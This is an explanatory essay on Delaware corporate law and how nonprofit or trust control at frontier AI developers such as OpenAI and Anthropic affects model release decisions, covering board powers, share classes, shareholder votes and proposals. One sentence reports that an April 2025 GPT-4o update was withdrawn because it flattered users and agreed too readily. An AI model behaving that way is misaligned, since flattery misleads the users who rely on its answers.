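# Can a Nonprofit Board Override Shareholders on the Release of a Frontier AI Model?

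## Who decides what in a company, and where a model release falls

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable AI systems of its time, and building one costs so much that most developers depend on outside investors. Two leading developers give a body with a public mission special rights over the company's board. At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of the for-profit company, OpenAI Group. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect a majority of the board and have no financial interest in the company. Fortune (2026) described each company as a public benefit corporation controlled by an entity with a mission. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must consider more than profit. These arrangements are meant partly to keep investors from forcing the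 release of a dangerous model.

A release decision is the choice to make a model available outside the company, delay it, restrict it or withhold it. Formal control over that decision is the legal right to make it, or to choose and remove the people who make it. Effective power is the ability to get the decision made on good information, carried out and not reversed. Company law deals mainly with formal control. OpenAI Group is a Delaware corporation, and so is Anthropic, according to its *Form S-1* (2026), the document it filed to sell shares to the public. Both have their headquarters in San Francisco, but Delaware law governs what their directors and shareholders may do to each other, because the state of incorporation sets those rules.

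### The board manages and the shareholders vote

The basic rule is section 141(a) of the Delaware General Corporation Law, in the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*. Under it, a company's board of directors manages the business or directs the people who manage it. Open Casebook, an online law textbook, explains that this authority belongs exclusively to the board, so shareholders, whom Delaware lawyers call stockholders, do not have it even though they own the business.

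Directors meet only occasionally, so the board typically appoints officers, such as the chief executive, to run daily business. It can also give almost all of its authority to a committee of one or more directors, although a committee may not change the bylaws (the company's internal rules) or act for the board on most matters that need a shareholder vote. The board itself acts by a majority of the directors present, so four votes can settle a question on a board of seven, unless the company's rules require a larger majority.

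Under an exception in Section 141(a) that matters a good deal for AI companies, the charter (the founding document a company files with the state) may assign some of the board's powers to someone else. Without such a clause, or a veto the company has granted by contract, even a very large shareholder has no right to tell the board what to do.

What shareholders do have is a vote on a short list of matters. The rules are in the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* and in three neighbouring parts of the code: *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock*, *Merger, Consolidation or Conversion*, and *Sale of Assets, Dissolution and Winding Up*. In outline, leaving aside exceptions and charters that demand larger majorities, they work like this:

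| Decision | Who starts it | Whose approval it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Electing directors | The company, at a yearly meeting | The candidates with the most shareholder votes win |
| Removing directors | Shareholders | Holders of a majority of the shares that vote for directors |
| Amending the charter | The board | A majority of the voting shares, plus a majority of any class whose special rights the change would harm |
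| Merging with another company | The board | A majority of the voting shares |
| Selling all or substantially all assets | The board | A majority of the voting shares |
| Dissolving the company | The board, or all voting shareholders together in writing | A majority of the voting shares, or all of them if the board has not acted |
| Releasing a model | Executives, under the board | The board, or whoever acts for it; no shareholder vote |

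Shareholders can choose and remove directors, but the board must propose almost everything else they vote on. A charter amendment, for example, has to start with the board, which cannot pass it against the will of a majority of shareholders, as Open Casebook points out. Investors who wanted a charter rule requiring every finished model to go on sale would therefore need the directors' help.

Releasing a model is an ordinary business decision, and so is holding it back for three more months of testing. *The Delaware Way*, Delaware's guide to its company law, distinguishes business decisions, which the board makes for the company, from some major transactions, which need the shareholders' consent as well as the board's approval. Even a launch that brings in most of the year's revenue is not a sale of substantially all assets, because a company that sells access to its best model still owns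 the model afterwards. An exclusive licence of the company's whole technology to one buyer might come close enough to such a sale to need a shareholder vote.

The board can decide on launches at a full meeting or leave them to the chief executive or a committee, and it can usually change the arrangement by passing a resolution. Its effective power can be weaker than its formal control, because directors know about an unreleased model mostly what the staff tell them. Section 141(e) protects directors who rely in good faith on officers' reports, so a board that approved a launch based on an over-optimistic safety report would probably not be liable, even though the public would already have the model.

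### Replacing the directors: share classes and control

Investors who dislike a release decision can try to remove the directors who made it. By default, each share carries one vote, and the holders of a majority of the voting shares may remove any director, with or without cause. A board that withheld a lucrative model would then keep its seats only as long as the holders of most of the shares tolerated it. If the charter or bylaws divide the board into groups whose terms end in different years, shareholders can normally remove directors only for cause, meaning misconduct or a similarly serious ground.

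Many companies depart from the defaults. Section 151(a), in the Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends*, lets a company issue several classes of shares with full, limited or no voting power, and with any special rights its charter sets out. Technology founders have used this heavily. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 151* gives the examples of Facebook and Google, whose founders got ten votes a share while the public got one vote or none. At Fox Corporation, Class B shares carry one vote each and Class A shares carry a vote only in rare cases, according to an opinion published by the Delaware Courts. Anthropic's founders hold a Class F share. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets this to mean that they will largely run the company indefinitely.

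Section 141(d) also lets a charter give one class of shares the right to elect particular directors. OpenAI's Class N stock, through which the OpenAI Foundation appoints directors, is one such class. In a hypothetical company, Fernhill AI, investors and employees hold 100 million common shares, which carry every right to dividends and sale proceeds. A nonprofit, the Fernhill Foundation, holds one "mission share", which earns nothing but elects four of the company's seven directors. The common shares elect the other three.

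The common shareholders have put up all the money, but they cannot remove the Foundation's four directors without cause, even by a unanimous vote. Section 141(k) reserves that vote to the class that elected the directors. If one of the four resigns, the remaining three can fill the seat, unless the company's rules provide otherwise. The common shareholders also could not abolish the mission share's rights by amending the charter, because the board would have to propose the amendment and the mission share would then vote on it as a separate class. The class's exclusive vote does not extend to removal for cause, however, so investors might claim that the four had given cause and try to remove them. The Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, would then decide who held the seats.

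The Fernhill Foundation is a controlling stockholder under Delaware law. Section 144 applies that term to a holder with any one of three things: a majority of the votes in director elections, the right to have its own nominees elected to seats carrying a majority of the board's voting power, or at least a third of the votes plus enough managerial authority to have the same power as a majority holder. None of these tests depends on how much money the holder has at stake, and the Foundation qualifies through its board seats alone. A more typical controlling stockholder is a venture capital fund. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) cites one that built up more than 65 percent of a start-up's stock and controlled its board.

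Being labeled a controlling stockholder exposes the Fernhill Foundation to some legal risk. Section 144 sets out approval procedures that protect a deal from challenge when the controlling stockholder gets "a financial or other benefit" that the other shareholders do not share. The Foundation would earn no money from halting a launch, so those rules seem a poor fit, though an investor might argue that progress on the Foundation's mission counts as the "other" benefit. Even then, the Foundation would owe damages as a controlling stockholder only for disloyalty, bad faith or an improper personal benefit.

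### Suing the directors: fiduciary duty and the public benefit corporation

Shareholders who cannot remove the directors may sue them for breach of fiduciary duty. This is a legal duty to make informed decisions (care) and to put the company's interests ahead of one's own (loyalty). *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023), a practice note for lawyers, explains that the duty exists to guide directors' use of capital that stockholders have entrusted to them, since stockholders do not make the decisions themselves. Under the business judgment rule, judges defer to directors who acted with care and loyalty, and do not ask whether a June launch would have earned more than a September one.

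In an ordinary company, though, directors may consider other people's interests only so far as this advances the shareholders' financial interests, as Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change of Control* (2026) explains. Such a board could still hold back a dangerous model, because a disaster would bring lawsuits, regulatory action and lost customers. A halt would be harder to defend if the board openly expected it to benefit outsiders at the shareholders' expense.

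The public benefit corporation (PBC), a form Delaware created in 2013, largely removes that difficulty. Section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of those whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a specific public benefit named in the charter. That benefit can be broad. The programmer Willison (2026) compared successive versions of Anthropic's charter language and found that the 2021 text promised to develop advanced AI "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", which later texts changed to "the long term benefit of humanity".

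A PBC director who strikes the balance is strongly protected if the decision is informed and disinterested and is not one that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. Owning some of the company's shares does not by itself make a director interested. The Court of Chancery applied this protection in July 2026. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026) describes the ruling as the court's first on the duties of PBC directors.

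All this allows a board to stop a release but does not require it to. Directors could study the same risks, weigh the same interests and decide to launch. People whom a dangerous model might hurt cannot enforce the duty to balance those interests, because under section 365(b) directors owe them no duty on account of that harm. Only shareholders can sue over it, and they need at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. In a listed company worth $100 billion, 2 percent would be $2 billion, so the $2 million threshold is a thousand times lower, and investors who want a model on the market can easily meet it. The company must also report to its shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but it need not publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it.

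### Withholding money and selling

Investors can gain influence over a company through financing, without a vote or a court ruling. Fan and Nguyen describe how venture capital firms usually ask for board seats and preferred shares in return for their investment. The preferred shares carry privileges that common shares lack, often including a veto over certain major corporate actions. When a start-up falls short of its plans and has to raise money at a lower valuation, the new investors may insist on a new board that they control. Financing can also shift ownership quickly. Simmerman and colleagues recount that, in the case that produced the July 2026 ruling, two existing investors bought convertible debt that would raise their share of the company from about 25 percent to nearly 85 percent.

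A frontier developer is exposed to investor pressure because it needs new capital so often, and if its board shelves its best model, the company loses revenue that would have attracted the next investor. Investors can also join staff in pressing the board, as they did after OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023.

Shareholders of a listed company can also sell their shares. The company loses no cash, because the buyer pays the seller, but if the share price falls, the company raises less from each new share it issues and its employees' stock is worth less. Investors may price in some of this from the start. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's duty to balance profit against its mission could lead some investors to discount the stock. None of these pressures changes who has the legal right to decide, but they can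 make that right harder to use, and they sometimes lead a board to give it away in the terms of a new investment.

### How a nonprofit with no owners can control a company

A nonprofit has no shareholders, so nobody can gain control of it by buying shares. In Delaware it can be a nonstock corporation, in which a governing body acts as the board and "members" take the place of shareholders. If it has no voting members, Delaware law lets the governing body dissolve it alone, and the people on that body typically choose their own successors. A majority of the governing body can also amend the nonprofit's charter, unless the charter requires the members' approval. Delaware law forbids a nonprofit nonstock corporation to merge with a PBC, which blocks one way of absorbing the nonprofit into the company beneath it.

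A nonprofit can control a for-profit company simply by holding the shares that elect its board. Company law does not require a shareholder to have owners of its own, and a trust can fill the same role because trustees may vote the shares they hold. Investors can then own most of the company's value while an organisation they cannot buy chooses its board.

The nonprofit's directors owe their fiduciary duty to its mission, while the company's directors owe theirs to the company and its shareholders, plus the balancing duty if it is a PBC. Someone who sits on both boards owes both duties, and a halt that plainly serves the mission may be harder to justify under the duty to the company. Because the nonprofit has no owners, no shareholders can vote out its board if it grows lazy or too friendly with the executives it is supposed to check. The main outside check is the state attorney general, who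 oversees charities.

### Three meanings of "override"

Suppose Fernhill AI has finished a model called Heron, and its testers find that Heron can help an amateur plan an attack on a power grid. The chief executive wants to add some filters and launch in two weeks, and the investors agree. Whether the Fernhill Foundation can override them depends on what "override" means, because people who argue about nonprofit control tend to use the word for three different powers.

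An override may mean stopping the release directly. If the Foundation's governing body resolves that Heron must not launch, that resolution binds nobody at the company under Fernhill's current charter, because the Foundation is a shareholder and shareholders do not manage. The Foundation would need a veto over launches, in the charter or in a contract. Its four appointees on the company's board can outvote the other three, order the launch stopped, and dismiss a chief executive who goes ahead anyway. But they act as directors of Fernhill AI, and must use their own judgment to weigh the shareholders' money against the people Heron might harm and the benefit named in the charter, though the Foundation can tell them its views.

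"Override" may also mean surviving the shareholders' attempt to remove the directors who stopped the release. Suppose the four directors have voted to hold Heron back, and investors want to remove them. At Fernhill the investors fail, because only the mission share can remove those four without cause. If instead all the shares elected all the directors in the ordinary way, the holders of just over 50 million common shares could remove the four without cause. A new board majority could then approve the launch, even though the halt had been lawful.

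The remaining meaning is choosing directors who would stop a dangerous release, and the Foundation exercises that power long before anybody has trained Heron. If it picked its four directors for their skill at raising money and running large organisations, they might listen to the chief executive, find the filters adequate and vote with the other three to launch. The shareholders would not have overridden anyone, and the Foundation would still have formal control. It could remove its four directors and elect others, provided that it heard about the launch in time and was prepared to reject the judgment of people it chose. A new board could switch Heron off even after the launch if the model ran only on Fernhill's own computers, but if the company had published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), no board could recall the copies other people had made.

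## Why shareholder votes are slow and weak for release decisions

Delaware law gives shareholders no vote on a launch, but a company could write one into its charter, and shareholders can often threaten to replace the directors. If investors dislike catastrophes as much as everyone else does, their votes might be enough of a brake, and a nonprofit or trust would add little. The argument that their votes are not enough runs like this:

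1. Companies decide on a release in days or weeks, and shareholders take longer than that to vote.
2. Shareholders do not see the confidential test results on which the decision depends.
3. Shareholders gain from a release, while people outside the company bear much of the harm if it goes wrong.
4. Nobody can undo some releases, so a vote held afterwards comes too late.

If all four claims are true, shareholder votes are a poor safeguard. A nonprofit may not be a better one, since its directors could also be slow or badly informed.

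### How long a vote takes

US companies typically hold one shareholder meeting a year, according to *Shareholders Rights and Shareholder Activism 2025* (Liekefett, Zaba and colleagues, 2025). A question that cannot wait for that meeting needs a special one. Under section 211(d) of the Delaware Code, only the board can call a special meeting unless the charter or bylaws authorize someone else. Without such a clause, shareholders who want to overrule the board must ask it to call the meeting.

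The company must then give voting shareholders 10 to 60 days' notice. A listed company normally needs longer, because brokers hold most of its shares for clients and the company has to ask them how many sets of voting papers they need. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies in the United States, normally requires the company to ask at least 20 business days before the record date, which determines who may vote. The record date must be at least 10 days before the meeting.

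Suppose that Fernhill AI is an ordinary listed company with no mission share. Its testers report on the model Heron on Monday 1 March, and the chief executive plans to launch it on 15 March. Even if the board called a special meeting on the day of the report, the broker search would delay the record date to 29 March and the meeting to 8 April, more than three weeks after the launch. In September, the SEC (2026) proposed cutting the search to five business days, which would move the meeting to 18 March, still three days after the launch. If Fernhill were unlisted and had no brokers to ask, it could hold the vote on 11 March, before the launch.

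Even then the shareholders could only replace the directors and hope that the new board met before the 15th.

Written consent is much faster than a meeting. Under section 228, shareholders can act without a meeting or advance notice if those with enough votes to win at a full meeting sign a document and deliver it to the company. The other shareholders find out afterwards. If three venture capital funds held 60 percent of the votes in an unlisted Fernhill, they could replace the whole board in an afternoon. So votes are not too slow for a private company with a few large investors, unless its charter forbids written consent. Many listed companies' charters do forbid it. Where a listed company allows it, campaigners must collect signatures from many holders, and the attempt fails unless enough arrive within 60 days of the first.

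Real launches leave about as little time as Heron's. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, GPT-5.1 on 12 November and GPT-5.2 on 11 December, with gaps of 97 and 29 days. Those gaps are a rough guide to how long anyone had to decide, since a company can start testing one model before it launches the previous one. A delay in the same year is a clearer guide. OpenAI had planned to publish an open-weight model, one whose weights anybody can download, in mid-July 2025. On 11 July Altman announced that the company needed more time for safety tests, and it published the model on 5 August. The delay lasted 25 days, while the fictional Fernhill needed 38 days just to hold a meeting.

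Slow shareholder votes suit general release policies far better than decisions about a single model whose dangers testers discovered last week. Shareholders could, for example, vote a year ahead on a rule that an outside laboratory must test every model before launch.

### Replacing directors: Exxon in 2021

Engine No. 1, a small investment fund that owned about 0.02 percent of ExxonMobil's shares, opened a campaign against the oil company on 7 December 2020. It argued that Exxon had invested badly and had no credible plan for a world that burned less oil and gas, and put forward four candidates for the board. Shareholders voted at the annual meeting on 26 May 2021, 170 days after the campaign began, and Exxon took another week to confirm that a third candidate had won. Large fund managers, including BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, backed some of the four.

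This famous victory gave Engine No. 1's candidates three of Exxon's twelve board seats. They could question managers but could not outvote the other nine directors. A campaign of the same length that began on the day OpenAI launched GPT-5 would have ended on 24 January 2026, when two successor models were already in use. Exxon was also an easier target than many technology companies, because each share carried one vote and every director stood for election each year. At a company that elects a third of its board each year, winning a majority takes two annual meetings.

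Much of the delay comes from nomination deadlines. Listed companies usually accept director nominations only during a set period some months before the annual meeting. Zeberkiewicz and Shaner (2020) explain that under most such bylaws, the period changes only if the company moves its meeting well away from the previous year's date, for example to more than 30 days before it or 70 days after. A fund that discovers a problem just after nominations close normally has to wait until the next year.

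The delay hurts investors who want to stop a launch more than those who want to reverse a halt. Opponents of a launch must win before launch day, while investors who want to reverse a halt can spend half a year on it, because the finished model stays on the company's computers and a new board can release it on taking office. By then, the model may have lost some of its value to newer rivals.

### What shareholders can find out

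Before a launch, the staff and contractors who tested a model know the most about its dangers. Developers often publish a safety report with a new model, but that is too late to inform a shareholder vote on whether to launch it.

Section 220 of the Delaware Code lets shareholders demand board minutes and the papers given to the board or its committees, if they have a proper purpose and describe what they want with reasonable precision. If the company refuses or does not reply within five business days, they can go to the Court of Chancery. The company may impose confidentiality and redact anything unrelated to the stated purpose. A raw test report that never went beyond the safety team is not on the standard list of records. To get it, a shareholder would have to show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the document was essential. A shareholder is unlikely to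 manage that in two weeks, and one who had heard nothing about Heron and power grids would not know what to ask for.

Directors have much better access to the company's records than shareholders do, because section 220 lets any director examine them for a purpose reasonably related to the job. The Fernhill Foundation's advantage in getting the test results therefore comes from the four people it puts on the company's board. As a shareholder, it has no better statutory right to the results than a pension fund that owns shares.

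A listed company cannot easily solve the problem by briefing its investors. A fund that learned of a dangerous result before the public did might be unable to trade the shares until the news came out, so many funds would prefer not to know. Large investors in private companies can negotiate for information, and some have a director of their own. The claim that shareholders vote without the relevant information is therefore much stronger for holders of listed shares than for a venture fund with a director on the board.

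### Who gains and who bears the harm

Suppose Fernhill is worth $100 billion, and launching Heron now, without fixing it first, would add $5 billion. Suppose also that there is a 1 percent chance that somebody uses Heron to cause a disaster, which would bankrupt Fernhill and do $1 trillion of damage to everybody else. Shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose no more than the value of their shares. Their expected loss is 1 percent of about $100 billion, or $1 billion, so the launch leaves them about $4 billion better off on average. The expected damage to outsiders is 1 percent of $1 trillion, or $10 billion. A shareholder who owns only Fernhill and cares only about money will vote to launch, even though the launch does more harm than good.

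The figures are invented, and shareholders would be more careful with different ones. If Heron had a 30 percent chance of causing $20 billion of damage, and courts made Fernhill pay for all of it, shareholders would want to wait because the expected bill of $6 billion would exceed the $5 billion gain. But no court can collect $1 trillion from a company worth $100 billion, and victims may find it hard to prove that a particular model helped an attacker. The threat of lawsuits therefore deters the largest disasters least, and those are the ones that most worry supporters of nonprofit control.

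A better reason to trust shareholders is that many of them own shares in almost every large company. Suppose an index fund holds 5 percent of Fernhill and 5 percent of every other large company, and $600 billion of the trillion dollars in damage would fall on those other companies. The fund's share of Fernhill's $4 billion gain is $200 million. Its share of the expected damage to the other companies is 5 percent of $6 billion, or $300 million. On these numbers, the fund should vote to delay for purely financial reasons.

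The Exxon vote gives this idea some support, since index funds voted against management. But Engine No. 1 also told them that Exxon was a poor investment, so the result does not show that they would sacrifice one company's profits to protect the rest of their holdings. The fund's choice also depends on the probability of disaster, which it has no good way to estimate. If its manager put that probability at 0.5 percent instead of 1 percent, the calculation would favour launching.

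Index funds mostly hold listed shares, so the investors with the most reason to be cautious usually have to wait for a shareholder meeting. The venture funds that could sign a written consent in an afternoon typically have more of their money in a handful of companies, so they have more to gain from a launch.

### Releases that nobody can undo

A developer can quickly withdraw a hosted model, which runs only on computers the developer controls or rents. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, on 25 April 2025 and began to remove it on 28 April because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. A shareholder vote could not have happened that quickly. But if Heron had already given someone a workable plan to attack the power grid, that person would still have the plan after the model was withdrawn.

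Altman said one reason for the delay in July 2025 was that published weights cannot be recalled. People who hold copies can also train away the model's safeguards. A shareholder vote on an open-weight model therefore has to come before publication to make any difference. If the model is hosted, a later vote could still limit the damage, though the board or the chief executive could have acted months earlier.

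### What happened to shareholder proposals on AI

Shareholders of listed companies have tried to influence AI policy through proposals, which the company prints in its proxy statement (the document that lists what shareholders will vote on) and puts to a vote at the annual meeting. SEC Rule 14a-8 determines which proposals the company must include. Many are precatory. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), precatory proposals only recommend or request an action, unlike a proposed change to the bylaws, so the board may lawfully ignore one that passes.

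A shareholder can wait more than a year for a vote, because a company can normally refuse a proposal that arrives less than 120 days before the anniversary of its last proxy statement. Alphabet, Google's parent company, filed its statement on 24 April 2026 and met on 5 June, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis by a financial data company. On the same schedule, proposals for the June 2027 meeting are due by 25 December 2026. A shareholder who becomes alarmed about a model in January 2027 would have to wait until June 2028 for a vote.

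Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4 percent in 2024 to 9.8 percent in 2025 and 7.6 percent in 2026, according to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote. In the table below, the 2025 figure for Microsoft comes from Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), a statement in favour of the proposal. The figure for one Amazon vote comes from the investor network PRI's *Report on data usage oversight in AI offerings at AMAZON.COM, INC*. The last column shows estimates of the 2026 result without the ten-vote shares held by founders and other insiders, which Amazon and Microsoft do not have. The Meta estimates are from a blog post, *Meta AGM Results*.

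| Company and request | 2025 | 2026 | 2026 without ten-vote shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet: report on the data used to train AI | 12.3% | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Alphabet: report on AI-generated misinformation | – | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Alphabet: give the audit committee responsibility for AI | – | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Meta: report on the data used to train AI | 9.9% | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Meta: data protection and AI chatbots | – | 6.6% | 21.3% |
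| Amazon: report on climate goals and AI data centres | 20.1% | 18.4% | – |
| Amazon: report on the data used to train AI | 10.8% | – | – |
| Microsoft: report on misuse of its AI and cloud services | over 26% | vote due 8 December | – |

None of these proposals asked a company to hold back a model, and none would have bound the board to do so.

Shareholder proposals fail partly because founders hold extra votes. Glass Lewis reports that founders control 60.8 percent of the votes at Meta and 52.9 percent at Alphabet, enough to defeat any proposal by themselves, while owning less than a fifth of either company's economic value. A proposal to give every Alphabet share one vote won 31.1 percent of the vote. Without the shares that carry ten votes each, support was an estimated 95.9 percent. The estimate assumes that all the ten-vote shares voted as the board recommended, because Alphabet does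 not publish results by class.

The AI proposals in the table would have lost even without the ten-vote shares, since none reaches 40 percent when those shares are removed. Support for the report about training data was no higher at Amazon, where each share has one vote. Amazon's 2026 proposal for a workers' advisory council on AI drew almost no support. Glass Lewis thinks that investors are reluctant to override a board unless somebody has identified a clear problem and a sensible remedy. Shareholders who proposed halting a launch would have to identify both without the confidential results. Outside investors do sometimes oppose managers, though. One of the Microsoft proposal's backers says that 56 percent of non-insider investors at Palantir, a data analysis company, voted for a human rights assessment.

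A shareholder proposal to stop a particular launch might never reach the ballot. Rule 14a-8 lets a company exclude proposals that concern its ordinary business or are improper under state law, and a proposal about one launch could be either. SEC staff used to tell companies whether they agreed with an exclusion, but they no longer do, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review*. A company now need only file its reasons at least 80 days before its final proxy statement. The change seems to have helped Amazon exclude proposals. Glass Lewis found that four of the twelve proposals Amazon tried to exclude in 2025 still went to a vote, but none of the seven in 2026 did.

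In September 2026, the SEC proposed abolishing Rule 14a-8. The proposal, *Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026), would let state law and each company's own documents determine what shareholders may propose. Holloway (2026) reports in *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027* that Microsoft has agreed to preserve its shareholders' proposal rights through that year.

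Supporters of proposals can argue that a losing vote still puts pressure on managers. The Alphabet analysis credits one proposal with influencing the company, because Alphabet set up a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025 and then cited it as a reason to reject the request for audit committee oversight. This is weak evidence, because Alphabet created the committee eight months before the vote and may have had other reasons for doing so.

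### Boards that shareholders cannot remove

Even if shareholder votes do little to stop a launch, taking them away does not necessarily make a company safer, because it protects a reckless board from investors as well as a cautious one. Alphabet and Meta have boards that outside investors cannot replace. Their founders could hold back a dangerous model for a year and keep control, but they could also release one over the objections of every other shareholder.

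A board that a nonprofit appoints must answer for a mission, while a founder with ten-vote shares may not have one. But somebody has to notice when the board neglects that mission. Shareholders have a financial reason to watch for incompetence, self-dealing and hidden bad news, even if they would be the wrong people to decide on Heron in two weeks. An attorney general can also watch the board, but has many other charities to supervise.

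Someone who accepts these points about slow votes and missing information could therefore still want investors to choose part of the board. At Fernhill, as first described, the investors' three directors cannot outvote the Foundation's four, but they can read the same test reports, ask why the board has not discussed them, and sue for access if the company withholds its records.

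## What the OpenAI Foundation can legally do

The OpenAI Foundation has stronger rights than the fictional Fernhill Foundation. It appoints every director of OpenAI Group, while Fernhill's appoints four of seven. One of the OpenAI Foundation's committees can also halt a release directly. These rights took their present form on 28 October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its for-profit business as a public benefit corporation.

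Until then the nonprofit had management-level control of the business, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end that control and leave the nonprofit to fund work in health care, education and science. It changed course after pressure from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The nonprofit now has less control than it had before, but more than OpenAI first proposed. Not For Private Gain, a campaign by lawyers and a former OpenAI employee, criticised the restructuring but calls the result a substantial improvement on the first proposal.

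The Foundation's rights come from three kinds of document. OpenAI Group's charter binds the company and its shareholders. The attorney general agreements record the promises OpenAI made to the two states, which in return did not oppose the restructuring. The remaining rights, including the details that matter most for a release, are in contracts between the Foundation and OpenAI Group that OpenAI has not published.

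### Appointing directors

The Foundation's power over OpenAI Group's board comes from its Class N stock, which nobody else holds. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation's board has the "sole power and authority" to appoint OpenAI Group's directors while the Foundation keeps this stock, and it can also remove them. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation can replace them at any time.

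The Foundation can act much faster than ordinary shareholders because it needs no broker search, notice period or campaign for votes. Its board had ten directors in September 2026. If all ten attended a meeting and an ordinary majority was enough, six of them could replace the entire board of a company that investors had valued at $852 billion.

The memorandum sets no expiry date for the right, but the Foundation's board may choose to give up the Class N stock. The right is "sole" only for appointing directors, and other shareholders have a limited power to remove them.

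### Removing directors: the two-thirds rule

OpenAI Group's shareholders can dismiss a director by a two-thirds vote, but shareholders other than the Foundation cannot dismiss more than a third of the board in any twelve-month period. Not For Private Gain cites Article V of the charter for this rule. Fernhill's investors could not dismiss a director without cause.

The larger the Foundation's ordinary stake, the harder the vote is to win. The stake was 26 percent when the restructuring closed. If each share carries one vote on removal, the rule requires two thirds of all votes rather than of votes cast, and the Foundation votes its whole stake against, then the other shareholders need 66.7 percent of all votes. They hold 74 percent, so about 90 percent of their votes would have to be for removal.

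Issuing new shares shrinks the Foundation's stake and makes removal easier. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, and Not For Private Gain (2026) estimates that this reduced the stake to 22.3 percent if all the money bought new shares. The last two rows below are hypothetical.

| Foundation's stake | Held by everyone else | Share of everyone else's votes needed to remove a director |
|---|---|---|
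| 26% (October 2025) | 74% | 90.1% |
| 22.3% (estimate after March 2026) | 77.7% | 85.8% |
| 20% | 80% | 83.3% |
| 10% | 90% | 74.1% |

Microsoft alone could have blocked a removal at the time of the restructuring. It held about 27 percent, and employees and other investors held 47 percent, far less than the two thirds required. With Microsoft's support, a removal would still have needed about 84 percent of the shares held by employees and other investors.

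Under these assumptions, not voting has the same effect as voting against removal. Removal would need far fewer votes if the rule excluded the Foundation's own shares, because two thirds of the other 74 percent is only 49 percent of all shares. Not For Private Gain reads the rule as including those shares, since it argues that the 26 percent stake makes removal harder.

Shareholders would not control the board even if they won the vote. OpenAI Group had nine directors in September 2026, so shareholders could dismiss at most three in a year, and the Foundation would fill the empty seats. If shareholders dismissed three directors in March 2027 for supporting a halt, the Foundation could appoint three others who also supported it, and shareholders could not dismiss anyone else until March 2028. If one director left to serve only on the Foundation's board, OpenAI Group would have eight directors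 and the limit would fall to two.

The dismissed directors could also keep any seats they held on the Foundation's board, where they would help choose their own replacements. The power to dismiss directors might still frighten one who values the position. Not For Private Gain argues correctly that any such power weakens the Foundation's control, but the one-third limit and the Foundation's right to fill vacancies protect that control better than its stake does. Even if the stake fell to 10 percent, investors could not put any candidate of their own on the board.

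However, nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board. Not For Private Gain points out that if their main loyalty is to the company, Class N stock mostly gives them more power against large shareholders such as Microsoft. It cites a February 2025 *Financial Times* report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, possibly to fend off an unsolicited takeover bid.

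### Six decisions that need the Foundation's approval

OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's prior written approval for six kinds of action. The left column summarises the list in the memorandum with the California Attorney General, and the right column gives each item's likely effect.

| Action that needs approval | What the approval protects |
|---|---|
| Amending the corporate governance guidelines | The company's rules for how its board works |
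| Amending Article III of the charter | The mission, and the directors' duty to it on safety |
| Agreeing to a "deemed liquidation event" or selling material assets | The Foundation's position if someone tries to buy the company or its technology |
| Issuing more Class N shares | The Foundation's exclusive right to appoint directors |
| Creating or issuing other shares that vote in director elections, with exceptions for Class B stock | The same right |
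| Amending the charter or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the Class N holder | The Foundation's other special rights |

A deemed liquidation event is typically a merger or sale that lets investors collect what the company owes them, as if it had been wound up.

The actions that require the Foundation's approval do not include releasing a model, hiring a chief executive or lobbying against a safety law. The approval rights protect a release decision mainly by preventing its opponents from changing the rules afterwards. Investors who lost an argument about a launch would need the Foundation's agreement to merge OpenAI Group into a company with an ordinary board, or to issue themselves shares that elect directors.

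The wording leaves some room for dispute. The fifth item lets OpenAI Group issue Class B stock in an acquisition without approval. This exception suggests that Class B stock carries some vote over directors, perhaps only on their removal. If so, a large acquisition paid for in Class B shares could dilute the Foundation's vote. Under the last item, the company could argue that an amendment needs no approval if it hurts every class of shareholder equally, because the harm to the Foundation would not be disproportionate.

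The Foundation can also approve a bad change, but it must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a material reduction in Class N rights. An incomplete notice does not count as filed, and the attorney general can hire experts to study the proposal at the Foundation's expense. The memorandum gives the attorney general time to object or sue but no veto. By September 2026 OpenAI had not amended the charter, according to Not For Private Gain.

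### The mission-only clause

Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests against other interests. On safety and security issues, however, OpenAI Group's charter requires directors to consider only the mission, and not "the pecuniary interests of ...". The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human work at least as well as people, benefits all of humanity.

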